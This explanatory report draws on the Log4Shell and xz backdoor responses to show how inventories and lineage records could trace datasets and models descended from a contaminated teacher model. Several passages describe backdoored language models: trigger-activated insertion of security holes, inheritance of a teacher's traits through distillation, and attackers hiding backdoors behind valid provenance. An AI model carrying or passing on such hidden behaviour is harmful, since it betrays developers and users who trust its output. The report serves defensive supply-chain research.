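# Tracing contaminated AI training data: lessons from Log4Shell and the xz backdoor

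## Software inventories, dependencies and distilled models

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions and the dependencies between them. Most programs use libraries that other people publish, and those libraries use further libraries. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, everyone who might be running it needs to find out whether their software contains it. An SBOM is meant to let them look this up instead of searching the software itself.

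Two emergencies, one accidental and one deliberate, have tested the idea. The first was Log4Shell, a flaw that surfaced in December 2021 in Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to log their activity. It let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the flaw was in a feature that Log4j's maintainers had accepted from a contributor in 2013 and that thousands of applications had since incorporated. The second emergency began on 29 March 2024, when Andres Freund, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), reported a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker, in xz, a compression tool that ships with many versions of Linux. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* describes a culprit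 who spent several years gaining maintainer status before planting the code in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

Developers of AI models could face a similar search. They often train one model on text generated by another, then publish the new model for others to adapt. If the model that generated the text turns out to contain a backdoor, someone has to find every dataset and model derived from it.

### What an inventory entry holds

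CISA's *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Cybersecurity* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with partner agencies abroad, compares an SBOM to a list of ingredients. An entry for one invented library might look like this:

```
name:          report-writer
version:       3.2.0
supplier:      Example Software Ltd
digest:        SHA-256 9f2c...41ab
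dependencies:  log4j-core 2.14.1
```

The name and version identify the release. The supplier is harder to identify, because a company that repackages somebody else's library also supplies it. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the current official list of fields, replaces "supplier" with "component producer" because the old term had proved ambiguous where distributors were involved.

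A digest, also called a hash, is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Running the same algorithm on the same file always gives the same string, and changing one character in the file gives a different string. Comparing digests therefore shows whether two files are identical, but not how closely two different files are related. That limit hardly matters for a library that people copy unchanged, but it matters a good deal for AI models, which people mostly copy in order to change them.

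The last line of the entry lists dependencies, the components that another component needs to work. Suppose the developers of a payroll program added report-writer to print payslips. Report-writer is a direct dependency of the payroll program because the program lists it. Report-writer needs log4j-core, the main part of Log4j, which the payroll developers never mentioned and may never have heard of. Log4j-core is a transitive dependency of the payroll program because it is included only through another component. Log4j usually reached its users this way, which according to CISA is why they had trouble finding it.

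Transitive dependencies make up most of what a large system contains. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) counts the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that cover the functions of a working AI system. The projects name 4,664 packages directly, and following every chain of dependencies to its end leads to 11,508. For each line of code in the projects an operator chooses, their dependencies add nearly four more.

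The public announcement of a flaw names the affected component and versions. The owner of the payroll program searches its SBOMs for them and finds log4j-core 2.14.1 two levels down. The owner then reads the supplier's security advisory, because a program can contain a library without calling the defective part. If the flaw is exploitable, the owner upgrades, or isolates the machine until an upgrade exists. Matching SBOMs against announced flaws is the use of SBOMs that researchers discuss most. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and found this use in 45 percent of them.

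A lookup that finds nothing should also be reliable. CISA wants recipients of an SBOM to be able to conclude that a new flaw does not affect them if the flawed component is not listed, but that conclusion is sound only if the SBOM lists dependencies at every level. According to CISA, the 2021 version of the official minimum covered only top-level dependencies. An SBOM for the payroll program could have met that standard by listing report-writer but not Log4j, which report-writer depends on. Under the 2026 version, an SBOM should also list transitive dependencies, and whoever compiles it should state which information is unknown and which is withheld.

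### From a teacher to a merged model

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives the desired outputs. Training from scratch is expensive, and few organizations do it. Most developers start with the weights of an existing model, called the base model, and fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller dataset for their own purpose.

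In distillation, a developer sends prompts to one model, the teacher, saves its answers, and trains another model, the student, to imitate them. The student is typically smaller and cheaper to run. The saved answers are synthetic data because a model generated them, whereas ordinary training data comes from human writing or measurement. They form a dataset that people who have never used the teacher can filter, mix with other material, upload under a new name and train on.

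A search that compares weights can miss the link between a distilled model and its teacher. A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base model's weights, but a distilled model may share no weights with its teacher and be connected to it only through the text it was trained on.

Developers can also merge several models by averaging their weights, without further training. The merged model inherits from each of its sources. These steps can form a chain. Suppose a teacher model T answers a hundred thousand programming questions, and someone collects the answers in a dataset D. A laboratory trains a student model S on D. A company fine-tunes S on its own code and publishes the result, F. A hobbyist then averages F with an unrelated model G and publishes the merged model M. The hobbyist knows about F and G but, much like the payroll developers with Log4j, may not know about the dependence on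 T.

Suppose that T has a backdoor. In a model, a backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a programming model might write sound code unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, in which case it inserts a security hole. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, whose work Cesarano and Monperrus cite, showed in 2017 that a maliciously trained model can pass standard validation while an attacker controls it through chosen inputs.

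Model files can also carry ordinary malicious code. In February 2024, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that contained code that ran on any machine that loaded them. A scanner can look for such code in the file, but a learned backdoor is in the weights, and as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, nobody can infer what a trained model will do by inspecting its contents alone.

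An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the SBOM to AI by listing a model's base model, datasets and software. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency Supply and Demand Based Paths Toward AIBOMs* (2026), CISA took the position that AI is software and that SBOMs should therefore cover models and the data they depend on. An AIBOM serves a different purpose from a model card, the descriptive page that accompanies many published models. According to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), a model card mainly documents behavior and intended use, while an AIBOM provides supply-chain information in machine-readable form.

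A search that starts from a bad teacher needs the lineage record in an AIBOM, which lists the models and datasets that went into a given model or dataset. An ordinary SBOM has no obvious place for this record. CISA defines a dependency as a component that is "necessary for the operation of the other", and a student can run without its teacher. Under a strict reading of that definition, a correct SBOM for student S would omit teacher T.

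In its voluntary guidelines on SBOMs for AI, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) uses a wider definition that also covers a component "largely derived from" another. The group asks for a model's lineage, such as the models used for distillation or fine-tuning and any known derivatives. For datasets, it asks for a digest, the data's origin and, if the data is synthetic, the method that produced it.

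### One graph and two directions of search

The chain from T to M is a small directed graph, a set of points with arrows between them. Each point, or node, is one fixed version of a model or dataset. Each arrow, or edge, means "was made from" and leads from an item to one of its sources:

M → F → S → D → T, and M → G

The graph contains no loops, because each item can only be made from things that already exist. If T's developers later train on text from M, the result is a new version of T with its own node.

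Cesarano and Monperrus describe such a lineage graph, and they treat a student model as the child of both its dataset and its teacher, which adds an edge directly from student S to teacher T. This edge is useful when nobody recorded where dataset D came from. When the records are complete, it adds nothing, because the path through D already leads to T. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) instead uses organizations as the nodes, with arrows from supplier to customer. Loops do occur in this graph, because two companies can supply each other. It helps identify whom to warn, but withdrawing a model requires a graph of the files.

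Following the arrows from an item leads to its ancestors. Write anc(M) for the ancestors of M, which are F, G, S, D and T. A complete inventory of M would list exactly these. The search after an incident runs against the arrows: it starts at one source and needs all its descendants, here desc(T), which contains D, S, F and M. In principle the one follows from the other:

desc(T) = all items v for which T is in anc(v)

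T's descendants are all the items that have T among their ancestors. Computing desc(T) from inventories requires an inventory for every item that might descend from T, including items held by strangers, and each inventory has to go back far enough to reach T. If one edge is missing, the search misses every item connected to T only through that edge. For example, if the company that made F never recorded that it started from S, the search misses both F and M, however carefully the hobbyist recorded F.

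The task is manageable for the owner of the payroll program, who only wants to know which of its own programs contain Log4j and can collect an SBOM for each. Nobody could do the same for all the software in the world. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that Log4j had no comprehensive "customer list", or even a list of the products that included it, and that this slowed defenders.

Developers trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on LAION-5B, a dataset of some five billion captioned pictures. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than a thousand items of child sexual abuse material in the dataset. It recommended that developers retire the models trained on LAION-5B and, where feasible, stop distributing them. As Cesarano and Monperrus recount, no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could automate the search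 for those models.

A partial search is possible where a public site records some of the edges. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) takes 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged and uses metadata tags on Hugging Face to trace which models others had fine-tuned from them. In the example above, such tags could lead from S to F, but not from T to D or from D to S, because a record of fine-tuning does not include those kinds of steps.

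### Exposed, affected, and how good a search is

An item is exposed if it contains the bad component or descends from it. It is affected if it carries the exploitable flaw or the harmful behavior. Exposure depends only on the graph's edges, so every member of desc(T) is exposed. Finding out whether an exposed item is also affected requires examining that item. The payroll program might contain Log4j but never use the defective feature. F might have lost the backdoor during fine-tuning. S might never have acquired it, although students can pick up a teacher's traits from data in which no reader would notice them.

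Two measures describe how well a search performs. Recall is the share of the true cases that the search finds, and precision is the share of its hits that are true cases:

recall = true cases found ÷ all true cases

precision = true cases found ÷ all hits

Both depend on what counts as a true case. Suppose T has 20 descendants, 5 of which carry the backdoor. A search returns 15 items, of which 12 are descendants, and 4 of those 12 carry the backdoor.

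| True case means | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| exposed (20 items) | 12 of 20, or 60% | 12 of 15, or 80% |
| affected (5 items) | 4 of 5, or 80% | 4 of 15, or 27% |

The same search looks mediocre at finding descendants and rather good at finding dangerous ones, though with many false alarms. Precision is also easier to check than recall. An investigator can estimate precision by examining the 15 hits, but measuring recall requires knowing about the 8 descendants that the search missed, and nobody has that list in a real incident. Recall figures therefore come mostly from experiments in which the researchers already knew the right answer.

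### What an accident and an attack have in common with a bad teacher

Tracing the descendants of a contaminated teacher model would resemble the Log4Shell search more than the xz one in size and depth. A popular teacher, like a popular library, can have descendants several steps away whose makers do not know the teacher exists. The Log4j search had some advantages, because nobody had tried to conceal the library, the announcement gave its name and versions, and suppliers had every reason to help. The difficulties that still arose are likely to arise again with models.

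The xz case adds an adversary who wants the records to mislead. Freund found that part of the backdoor existed only in the packaged release files, so someone reading the project's public source code would not have seen it. A teacher model can present the same problem in a worse form. Cesarano and Monperrus consider an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and uses it to produce a backdoored model with valid provenance documents. An outsider can sometimes rebuild ordinary software from source and compare digests, but two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights, so a mismatch would not prove tampering.

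With a backdoored teacher model, an attacker would hide the fault, as in the xz case, and honest developers would then spread it unknowingly, as with Log4Shell. In both software cases, the affected products contained the bad code, so a sufficiently thorough scan could in principle recognize it, but a student model contains no copy of its teacher for a scanner to find.

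## How organizations searched for Log4j

The flaw was in how the Log4j library handled the text it recorded. Programs log much of what outsiders send them, such as a name typed into a login form. If that text contained an instruction in a certain format, Log4j carried out the instruction. One kind of instruction made it contact a server through JNDI, a Java interface for looking up data and objects by name. An attacker could supply the address of a server they controlled, and Log4j would load and run code from it. Senator Gary Peters said that typing 12 characters was enough, according to *Responding to and Learning from the Log4Shell Vulnerability* (2023), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' record of a February 2022 hearing.

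### Four fixes in 18 days

On 24 November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Log4j. Apache's volunteers work in public, and from 29 November anyone could read their proposed changes. They added a fix to the source code on 5 December and posted a test version the next day, without a security advisory. On 9 December BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posted a partly blacked-out screenshot of a working attack on WeChat. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which reconstructed the events after the report, thought someone might have worked out the flaw from the test version, but could not confirm it. Apache brought its release forward and published version 2.15.0 on 10 December.

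Defenders had almost no head start. One company saw scanning for the flaw jump less than two hours after its publication. Another company found traces of exploitation from 1 December, but judged them consistent with someone testing the engineer's original demonstration.

The versions first identified as vulnerable ran from 2.0-beta9, which introduced the JNDI feature, to 2.14.1. Researchers then examined Log4j more closely and found more flaws.

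| Made public | Flaw | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December | attackers can run their own code (Log4Shell) | 2.15.0 |
| 14 December | a second way to run code | 2.16.0 |
| 14 December | a way to run code in the old 1.2 series | move to version 2 |
| 18 December | a way to make the program stop responding | 2.17.0 |
| 28 December | a way to run code for attackers who can edit the logging settings | 2.17.1 |

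Each discovery changed which copies counted as vulnerable. On 13 December CISA (2021) was advising people to upgrade to 2.15.0, and a day later 2.15.0 needed replacing too. If the owner of the payroll program had replaced version 2.14.1 on 10 December, they would have had to replace the same copy three more times before the new year to keep up with the fixes. The Board reported confusion and "patching fatigue" among defenders.

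Organizations also could not treat every version below the latest as vulnerable, because Apache repaired older series for people who could not move to a newer Java. By 28 December, CISA's *Apache Log4j Vulnerability Guidance* recommended 2.12.4 and 2.3.2 alongside 2.17.1, although the higher-numbered 2.16.0 was out of date. In *Mitigate Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (2021), an emergency directive, CISA asked US federal agencies to report only vulnerable 2.x versions. The official count therefore excluded the 1.x series, which Apache had stopped supporting in 2015.

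When the definition of a vulnerable version changes, a team with an inventory of exact versions only has to run a new query. A team that relies on a scanner has to update the scanner and run it on every machine again. Similarly, investigators tracing a contaminated teacher model might blame one release and later find the backdoor in an earlier release as well. Lineage records would let them extend the search without examining any model again, but only if the records name exact releases and not just a model family.

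### What scanners could detect

Responders relied heavily on scanners. A network scanner tests machines from outside, typically by sending a harmless version of the attack and checking whether the target contacts a server that the tester controls. A positive result is strong evidence because it shows the flaw at work, but a negative result is much weaker because the scanner may not have tried the one input that the program logs. CISA also warned that a public-facing program not written in Java could pass malicious text to a Java system behind it.

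Many organizations told the Board that, with so many people scanning, they could not distinguish attackers from researchers. Five days after disclosure, the network company Cloudflare observed 400 exploitation attempts per second. Akamai, another network company, attributed about 57 percent of the first week's activity to known malicious actors.

A file scanner looks for Log4j on a machine's disk. Java programs ship as archives, which can contain other archives, much as one zip file can hold another, so Log4j may be several layers down. Tenable's *Apache Log4j Detection Improvements* explains that the security company's check looked inside an archive but did not open any archives nested within it. Red Hat's *Issue while scanning nested jars* describes a case in which the company's scanner missed Log4j inside an add-on from the monitoring company New Relic. The scanner still detected other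 vulnerabilities, so nothing about the results would have looked wrong.

According to CPO Magazine, the security company Rezilion tested nine commonly used Log4j scanners and found that none could detect the library in every file format. The result does not show what share of the copies in real systems the scanners would have missed.

Some developers had copied Log4j's compiled code into their own packages instead of keeping it as a separate archive. *Log4j Vulnerability Alert*, from the software company JFrog, reported that in about 30 percent of the packages with copied code, Log4j was also missing from the list of transitive dependencies. A tool that only looked for the archive or read the list would have missed Log4j in those packages.

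CISA pointed defenders to a public list of digests for identifying vulnerable versions of Log4j, though it had not validated the list. Defenders could not use such a list to find copies that a developer had rebuilt or altered.

Scanners also raised false alarms. *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software* (Wen and Peng, 2026) attributes many of them to tools that mainly identify the installed version and do not check whether an attacker could exploit it. Emergency repairs could also cause false alarms. Some security teams could not upgrade at once, so they deleted the file inside Log4j that contained the faulty feature. Those copies were no longer vulnerable, but a version check would still have flagged them because their version number had not changed. CISA preferred upgrading, partly because tracking these partial repairs created extra work.

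### Asset databases, vendors and a public list

Many large organizations keep an asset database, which lists their machines and the products installed on them. These databases could show which servers ran a given product, but usually not which libraries the product contained. They were more useful when combined with other sources. Israel's National Cyber Directorate told the Board that it had merged such a database with scanner results and data from internet providers.

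A register is also less useful if it is not kept up to date. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, many organizations spent days finding and repairing vulnerable systems because their asset databases and SBOMs were out of date and inaccurate. In April 2022 CISA cautioned that early searches might have covered only part of an organization's assets. It told organizations to include software they had written themselves and systems that could not be reached from the internet. Organizations might also know little about applications that other companies ran for them in the cloud.

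Organizations mostly had to ask vendors whether the software they had bought contained Log4j. Two days after disclosure, CISA director Jen Easterly warned that end users would be "reliant on their vendors" (CISA, 2021). Vendors sometimes depended on their own suppliers. Brad Arkin, chief security and trust officer of the networking company Cisco, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that Log4j had sometimes reached Cisco inside a larger component from another supplier. Cisco then had to find out whether its product ever ran the Log4j code or only contained it.

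A vendor could therefore determine whether a product was affected, which was generally not possible with a file scanner. But customers had to wait for the vendor's answer and often had to take it on trust. The Board found that some customers remained worried even after vendors reported updates, because their applications depended on one another in complicated ways.

CISA's public list of affected products saved customers from asking every vendor separately. The agency opened it on 13 December with help from the security researcher Kevin Beaumont and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Anyone could propose additions, and contributors were in effect compiling by hand the missing list of products that used Log4j. By January 2022, according to ExecutiveGov, CISA had received more than 2,800 submissions.

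Federal agencies had until 23 December to check the software in their internet-facing systems against CISA's *Software List* and to ask CISA to add any missing products. Each entry had one of five statuses: affected, not affected, fixed, under investigation or unknown. Unknown was the default, so the list did not always show whether a product was affected. The entries for the vendors 2N and 3CX were still marked unknown when CISA updated them on 12 January 2022. A list of commercial products also could not help organizations check software they had written themselves. In its directive, CISA told agencies to combine the list with scans, code analysis and manual checks. CISA last changed the list in November 2022 and has since archived it.

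The list worked as well as it did because vendors could find Log4j by examining their own products. The developer of a distilled model would need to know where its training data came from to contribute to a similar list for a teacher model.

### What the Cyber Safety Review Board found

The US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board to study major cyber incidents, and Log4j was its first case. The board's members came from federal agencies and companies such as Google and Microsoft. Over 90 days, they gathered evidence from nearly 80 organizations and individuals through interviews and written questions.

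Participation was voluntary, and some companies declined or did not reply, including Apple, VMware and Sonatype, which runs the Java library repository Maven Central. The Board acknowledged that it had missed some sectors, such as medical devices, and that organizations outside the United States might have had different experiences. The accounts it collected are well informed, but they cannot show how common any of the experiences were.

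The Board spoke with groups representing organizations that used SBOMs, and none reported having used one to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The Board did not state how many organizations these groups represented, so the finding could rest on a few users or many.

The Board named three weaknesses in the SBOMs of the time, and each would have made this search harder. Some SBOMs lacked version information, so they could show that a product contained Log4j but not whether that copy needed replacing. Field descriptions varied, which makes it hard to write one query that works on every SBOM. Partly for that reason, recipients had little automation for reading SBOMs, so an organization with hundreds of products would have had to check much of the data by hand.

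One federal cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about what 16 people work in a year. That figure covers the department's whole response, and the Board did not break it down, so the number of hours spent searching is unknown. The work also delayed other tasks, including fixing other vulnerabilities.

Nobody knows what share of the vulnerable copies these searches found. The Board expected some to remain in use for a decade or longer. BetaNews' *Three out of four organizations are still vulnerable to Log4Shell* (2022) reports that Tenable analyzed more than 500 million tests and found 72 percent of organizations still vulnerable in October 2022. That percentage does not distinguish copies nobody had found from copies that were found but not repaired.

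The Board learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, but it also found that many organizations did not collect information about exploitation and that reporting was largely voluntary. The small number of known attacks is therefore not good evidence that organizations searched thoroughly.

### Did SBOMs cut the search from weeks to hours?

Some people give a more favorable account of SBOMs. They claim that organizations with SBOMs identified the vulnerable component in a few hours, while others took weeks to determine their risk. If this were well established, it would be the strongest available evidence that inventories work in an emergency.

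The comparison appears in the introduction to a 2023 review of the benefits and challenges of SBOMs. The reviewers ran two Google searches in November 2022, collected the first 100 results of each, and kept 62 of the 200 articles. They stated the comparison as background, citing two pieces published by security companies, and did not find it by analyzing the 62 articles.

The first piece, from ReversingLabs (2021), came out less than a week after the flaw became public, too early to report searches that took weeks, and gives no search times. In it, ReversingLabs predicts that an SBOM would almost certainly list Log4j, which would show an organization where it was vulnerable. The company's chief software architect, Tomislav Pericin, adds that people still compile many SBOMs by hand and that keeping them current is difficult.

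The second is Contrast Security's *One year after Log4Shell, firms still struggle to hunt down Log4j* (2022), an interview with the company's own head of security, David Lindner. Lindner estimated that many organizations had spent weeks finding and fixing their copies of Log4j, and said they lacked accurate asset management or SBOMs. His estimate somewhat supports the figure of weeks, although it covers repairs as well as the search.

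Neither piece describes an organization that used an SBOM and finished within hours, though some may have. Both companies also had a commercial interest, since ReversingLabs sells an SBOM tool and Contrast sells protection for running applications. The reviewers also found 14 articles that raised doubts about the value of SBOMs, including a lack of data on their effectiveness.

Cisco's search is better documented. Arkin testified to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the company learned of the flaw on Thursday 9 December and knew within about 72 hours where it had to change its code. After Heartbleed, a similarly widespread flaw in 2014, Cisco had taken 50 days to list the software that needed updates. Arkin credited the improvement to past lessons and investments in automation and security. He did not mention using SBOMs in the search, but said they had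 the potential to automate what still took "a lot of human elbow grease".

The comparison with Heartbleed is imperfect because Heartbleed involved different software and Cisco's products had changed in the meantime. Cisco was also searching code it maintained, which is easier than searching products bought from others. Even so, the company evidently had good information about which of its products contained Log4j. An SBOM is supposed to provide this information, so the case gives some support to keeping inventories, whatever their format.

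Few organizations had usable SBOMs in December 2021, so the Board's finding that nobody used one does not show whether SBOMs work. Only that July had the US government published its first official minimum for their contents, which did not cover transitive dependencies. In a 2022 Linux Foundation survey of 412 organizations, only 18 percent used SBOMs across nearly all of their business.

The record therefore shows inventories that were missing, shallow, outdated or hard to use. It includes no case in which someone searched a complete, current SBOM for Log4j, successfully or not. In a press call covered in The CyberWire's *CISA discusses progress on Log4shell (as other open-source vulnerabilities are reported)* (2022), CISA's Eric Goldstein argued that the incident showed the need for widespread use of SBOMs. His conclusion is plausible, given how badly the search went without them, but the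 incident did not test it.

A fair test would compare how long similar organizations with and without current SBOMs took to list their affected systems. Some doubt would remain, because an organization that kept good SBOMs in 2021 probably also had good asset records and experienced staff. The first emergency involving a contaminated teacher model could produce equally ambiguous evidence about lineage records. The G7 guidelines on these records date only from 2026, so if investigators find the records useless, the reason may be that few developers have started keeping them properly.

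### What the effective responders had in common

According to the Board, the organizations that responded best knew where their systems used Log4j and had the technical staff and established procedures to assess the risk and act on it. Some of the more experienced ones brought together people from security, IT operations and product teams, and set up a coordinating group that contacted outside suppliers. Few organizations managed all this as quickly as was needed.

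This description is partly circular, since an organization that understands where it uses Log4j has already done most of the searching. The Board also published no measure of how well each organization responded. Its accounts of particular responders are more informative. Israel's cyber directorate attributed its quick repairs to having people and resources already assigned to critical infrastructure. Like Cisco after Heartbleed, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had prepared because of an earlier emergency. It had revised its procedures after serious flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, earlier in 2021, and it used a new scoring system to decide how much coordination Log4j required.

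Pressure from regulators may have led some of the others to act. In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, warned that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumer data from Log4j. CISA told the Board of anecdotal reports that the warning had prompted a good deal of repair work.

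## How the xz backdoor was discovered and located

Many programs compress files with liblzma, the xz library. Lasse Collin, who had helped design the xz format, maintained the project as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him a small, harmless patch, and more followed. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox reconstructs the next two years from public messages and code changes. From April 2022 other accounts wrote to the project's mailing list to complain about slow progress and demand a new maintainer. Cox thinks they were probably fakes, since many of their email addresses appear nowhere else online. Collin, short of time and in poor health, gradually handed over control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and from March 2023 built the releases.

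Jia Tan did a great deal of real work. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches across several projects. In hindsight, Jia Tan's involvement in so many parts of xz looks unusual, but *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) concludes that such a person is still hard to tell from an enthusiastic volunteer.

### From the release package into the library

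On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added files to xz's public code. They looked like test data but contained hidden code, which did nothing by itself. Version 5.6.0 came out the next day, and its release package included an altered build script that was missing from the public code. Linux distributions compile such packages into software that their users can install. When Debian or Fedora compiled this one, the script inserted the hidden code into liblzma, without anyone breaking into the distributions' machines. Version 5.6.1, released on 9 March, contained a revised backdoor.

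The backdoor targeted the SSH server, the program that lets administrators log in to a machine remotely. It let anyone with a particular secret key run commands without logging in. OpenSSH, the usual SSH server, does not use liblzma. But Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, which manages a machine's background programs. Systemd's library depended on liblzma, so xz was a transitive dependency of the SSH server on those systems.

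Datadog Security Labs' *The XZ Utils backdoor (CVE-2024-3094)* (2024) and NSFOCUS's *XZ Utils Backdoor Vulnerability (CVE-2024-3094) Advisory* list the distributions that shipped versions 5.6.0 or 5.6.1. Together with Cox's timeline, they give these dates:

| Distribution | Where the two versions appeared | When |
|---|---|---|
| Debian | unstable, later testing | 26 February to 28 March |
| Fedora | Rawhide and the Fedora 40 beta | 4 March or earlier, until about 29 March |
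| openSUSE | Tumbleweed and MicroOS | 7 to 28 March |
| Kali Linux | regular packages | 26 to 28 March |
| Arch Linux | regular packages and images | 24 February to 28 March |

Early lists disagreed about whether Fedora 40 was affected. The Cloud Security Alliance marked it as unaffected, but Red Hat, which sponsors Fedora, later confirmed that nightly builds of the beta had contained the backdoor. Red Hat's commercial system never contained it and, as far as anyone knows, neither did the stable version of Debian.

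Arch and Homebrew distributed the bad versions, but their users were apparently not affected. Arch had not modified its SSH server, so the backdoor could not reach it. Homebrew installs software on Macs, and the build script inserted the code only on a certain type of Linux system.

### A delay of half a second

Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, was using Debian's unstable version. For some weeks he had noticed that SSH logins used a surprising amount of processing power, and he had seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Freund timed a login attempt under a made-up username. It took 0.299 seconds with the old liblzma and 0.807 seconds with the new one. The extra time came from slow preparatory work that the backdoor had to do.

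Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but then found the same code in the original release. He first reported it to Debian's security team on 27 March, according to Red Hat, or 28 March, according to Cox. The public warning followed on 29 March.

Others had already seen symptoms. Valgrind errors appeared on Red Hat's distributions on 4 March, 25 days before the warning. Jia Tan, who had created the backdoor, published a supposed fix that Cox calls a misdirection, then quietly changed the backdoor so that it no longer caused the errors.

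The attack might also have failed without anyone noticing. On 5 March systemd's developers accepted a change, proposed for unrelated reasons, that stopped its library from loading liblzma. According to Cox, the change would apparently have cut the backdoor's route to the SSH server once distributions adopted it. Just Security's *Software Backdoor is a Wakeup Call for Cybersecurity* attributes the discovery to happenstance. That seems fair, but Freund's persistence also mattered, because most people would not investigate a half-second delay.

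### Why accurate records gave no warning

Freund discovered that a component was bad. Locating every machine and product that contains it is a separate task. An SBOM can help with that task, but it is almost no help in discovering that a component is bad.

An SBOM for a system with the backdoored library would have listed xz-utils, version 5.6.1. A practitioner writing for DZone points out that this entry would have been accurate. Until 29 March no public database marked the version as bad, so a lookup would have found nothing wrong. Just Security also doubts that requiring an SBOM would have been enough to detect the backdoor.

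The producer field would also have been correct. On 28 March, the day before the public warning, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt version 5.6.1. The request, preserved on Launchpad as *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, begins by accurately introducing Jia Tan as "one of the upstream maintainers for XZ Utils".

Digital signatures have the same limit. A signature lets the recipient check that a file came from the holder of a particular secret key and has not changed since it was signed. This protects against an outsider who swaps the file in transit, but the xz attacker was producing the official releases. Within an hour of Freund's message, Liguori (2024) warned on the same mailing list that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key and could easily have altered older releases too. A valid signature therefore could not show which earlier versions were safe. Digests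 others had recorded before the attacker gained control would be better evidence, because the attacker could not change them afterwards.

Comparing the release package with the public code would have revealed the altered build script, but many projects add files when they prepare a release, so the extra file was not suspicious in itself, according to Cox. After the discovery, Arch Linux and the operating system Haiku switched to building xz from the public code. This blocks a script that exists only in the release package, but it does not stop a maintainer who puts the whole backdoor in the public code and hopes nobody reads it closely.

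Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Chain*, examined how much established security frameworks would have helped. They listed the attackers' techniques from 106 reports on three attacks, including xz, and matched them to recommended precautions. They found 29 precautions that counter at least one technique used against xz. SLSA, a short framework for protecting the build process, contains two of them (7 percent). Its share was similarly low for the other two attacks, at 8 and 9 percent.

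A more direct remedy is to stop relying on one maintainer, which is the weakness Jia Tan exploited. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes that several people review each component and that testers run it in isolation before certifying it. The isolated test is less convincing, because Freund found that the backdoor stayed inactive in several situations an investigator might set up. A backdoored model would be hard to test for the same reason.

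### The search after 29 March

Once Freund had published the version numbers, finding the backdoored copies was fairly simple. A user could run xz's version command and look for 5.6.0 or 5.6.1. Datadog recommended this check but cautioned that it relies on possibly backdoored software to report its own version. The distribution's list of installed packages gives the same information without running xz.

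Detectors examined the library file. Freund's message included a script by Vegard Nossum that finds the copy of liblzma used by the SSH server and searches it for a sequence of bytes from the backdoor. The script reports only "probably vulnerable" or "probably not vulnerable". Less than three hours later, Weckbecker (2024) posted a detection rule for the malicious file that the build process inserted. Red Hat had written its own rules the day before, while the discovery was still confidential. It had also looked up the file's digest on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, and found nothing. A digest can identify a malicious file only after someone has reported it.

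Red Hat brought in CISA, and 48 organizations exchanged findings before the announcement. Red Hat also assigned the backdoor a CVE number, the standard identifier for a software flaw, although malware normally does not get one. It did so partly because the problem affected a specific name, version and release, and partly because the industry needed a common identifier to search for.

Records differ on which versions were affected. OSV's *Xz* (2024), the record that software can match against an inventory, lists only 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Debian's *xz-utils security update* gives a wider range of compromised packages, starting with 5.5.1alpha-0.1, which Debian received on 1 February. A search for the two official numbers would miss that package. It is unclear whether the package contained any of the backdoor, because Cox dates the hidden code to 23 February, but *Wolves in the Repository* puts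 the first backdoor commit on 22 January.

A search by version number could also flag machines that Debian had already repaired. A package manager normally replaces an older version with a newer one, so Debian could not simply offer 5.4.5 to people who had 5.6.1. It named the clean package 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1, which a search for any version beginning with 5.6.1 would match. According to CNCF, other distributors also had trouble reverting their systems to an earlier version.

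At first, nobody knew which earlier version was safe to return to. *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024), from CISA, suggested version 5.4.6. By Cox's account, Collin's last release before the attack was 5.4.1, so CISA was recommending another version built by the attacker. In Debian's *consider downgrading xz-utils further*, developers worried that they did not fully understand the malicious code or know whether earlier versions contained preparations for it. Gentoo, another distribution, had gone back to 5.4.2, which was also Jia Tan's work. The OSV record, last updated in November 2026, still lists only the two versions originally identified as compromised, so it seems that no others have been found.

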